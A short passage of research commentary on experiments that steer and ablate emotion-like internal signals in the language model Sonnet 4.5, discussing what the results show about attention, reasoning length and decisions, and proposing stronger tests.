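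The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 do not show that an emotion signal reorganises how the model processes a prompt, but they don't justify the stronger claim that no such reorganisation happens. The model's fixed structure doesn't rule it out, because attention weights change with every prompt and a reasoning model can write more or less before it answers. Researchers could measure whether a fear signal makes attention heads give more weight to a threat and less to the points on offer, and whether it changes how many tokens the model writes before it decides.

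E-STEER gives weak evidence of such changes, since steering toward high arousal tended to end the model's reasoning early. But the model might also have stopped early because steering damaged it, and since the steering was constant, the result can't show whether the effect would last without it. A stronger test would let the prompt activate the signal, or remove the steering after a few tokens, and then track attention and behaviour through the rest of the task.

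Researchers can test whether an emotion signal influences a decision without settling whether the model has emotions, which is a stronger claim. If holding a fear signal at its neutral value removes two-thirds of the shift in the margin, the model uses that signal in the choice, whether or not the signal also narrows its attention.

Their objection still matters for predicting what else the signal will do. In people, fear tends to narrow attention and speed up decisions as well as increase caution. If a model's fear signal only makes it more cautious, developers have no reason to expect the other effects and should test for each separately.
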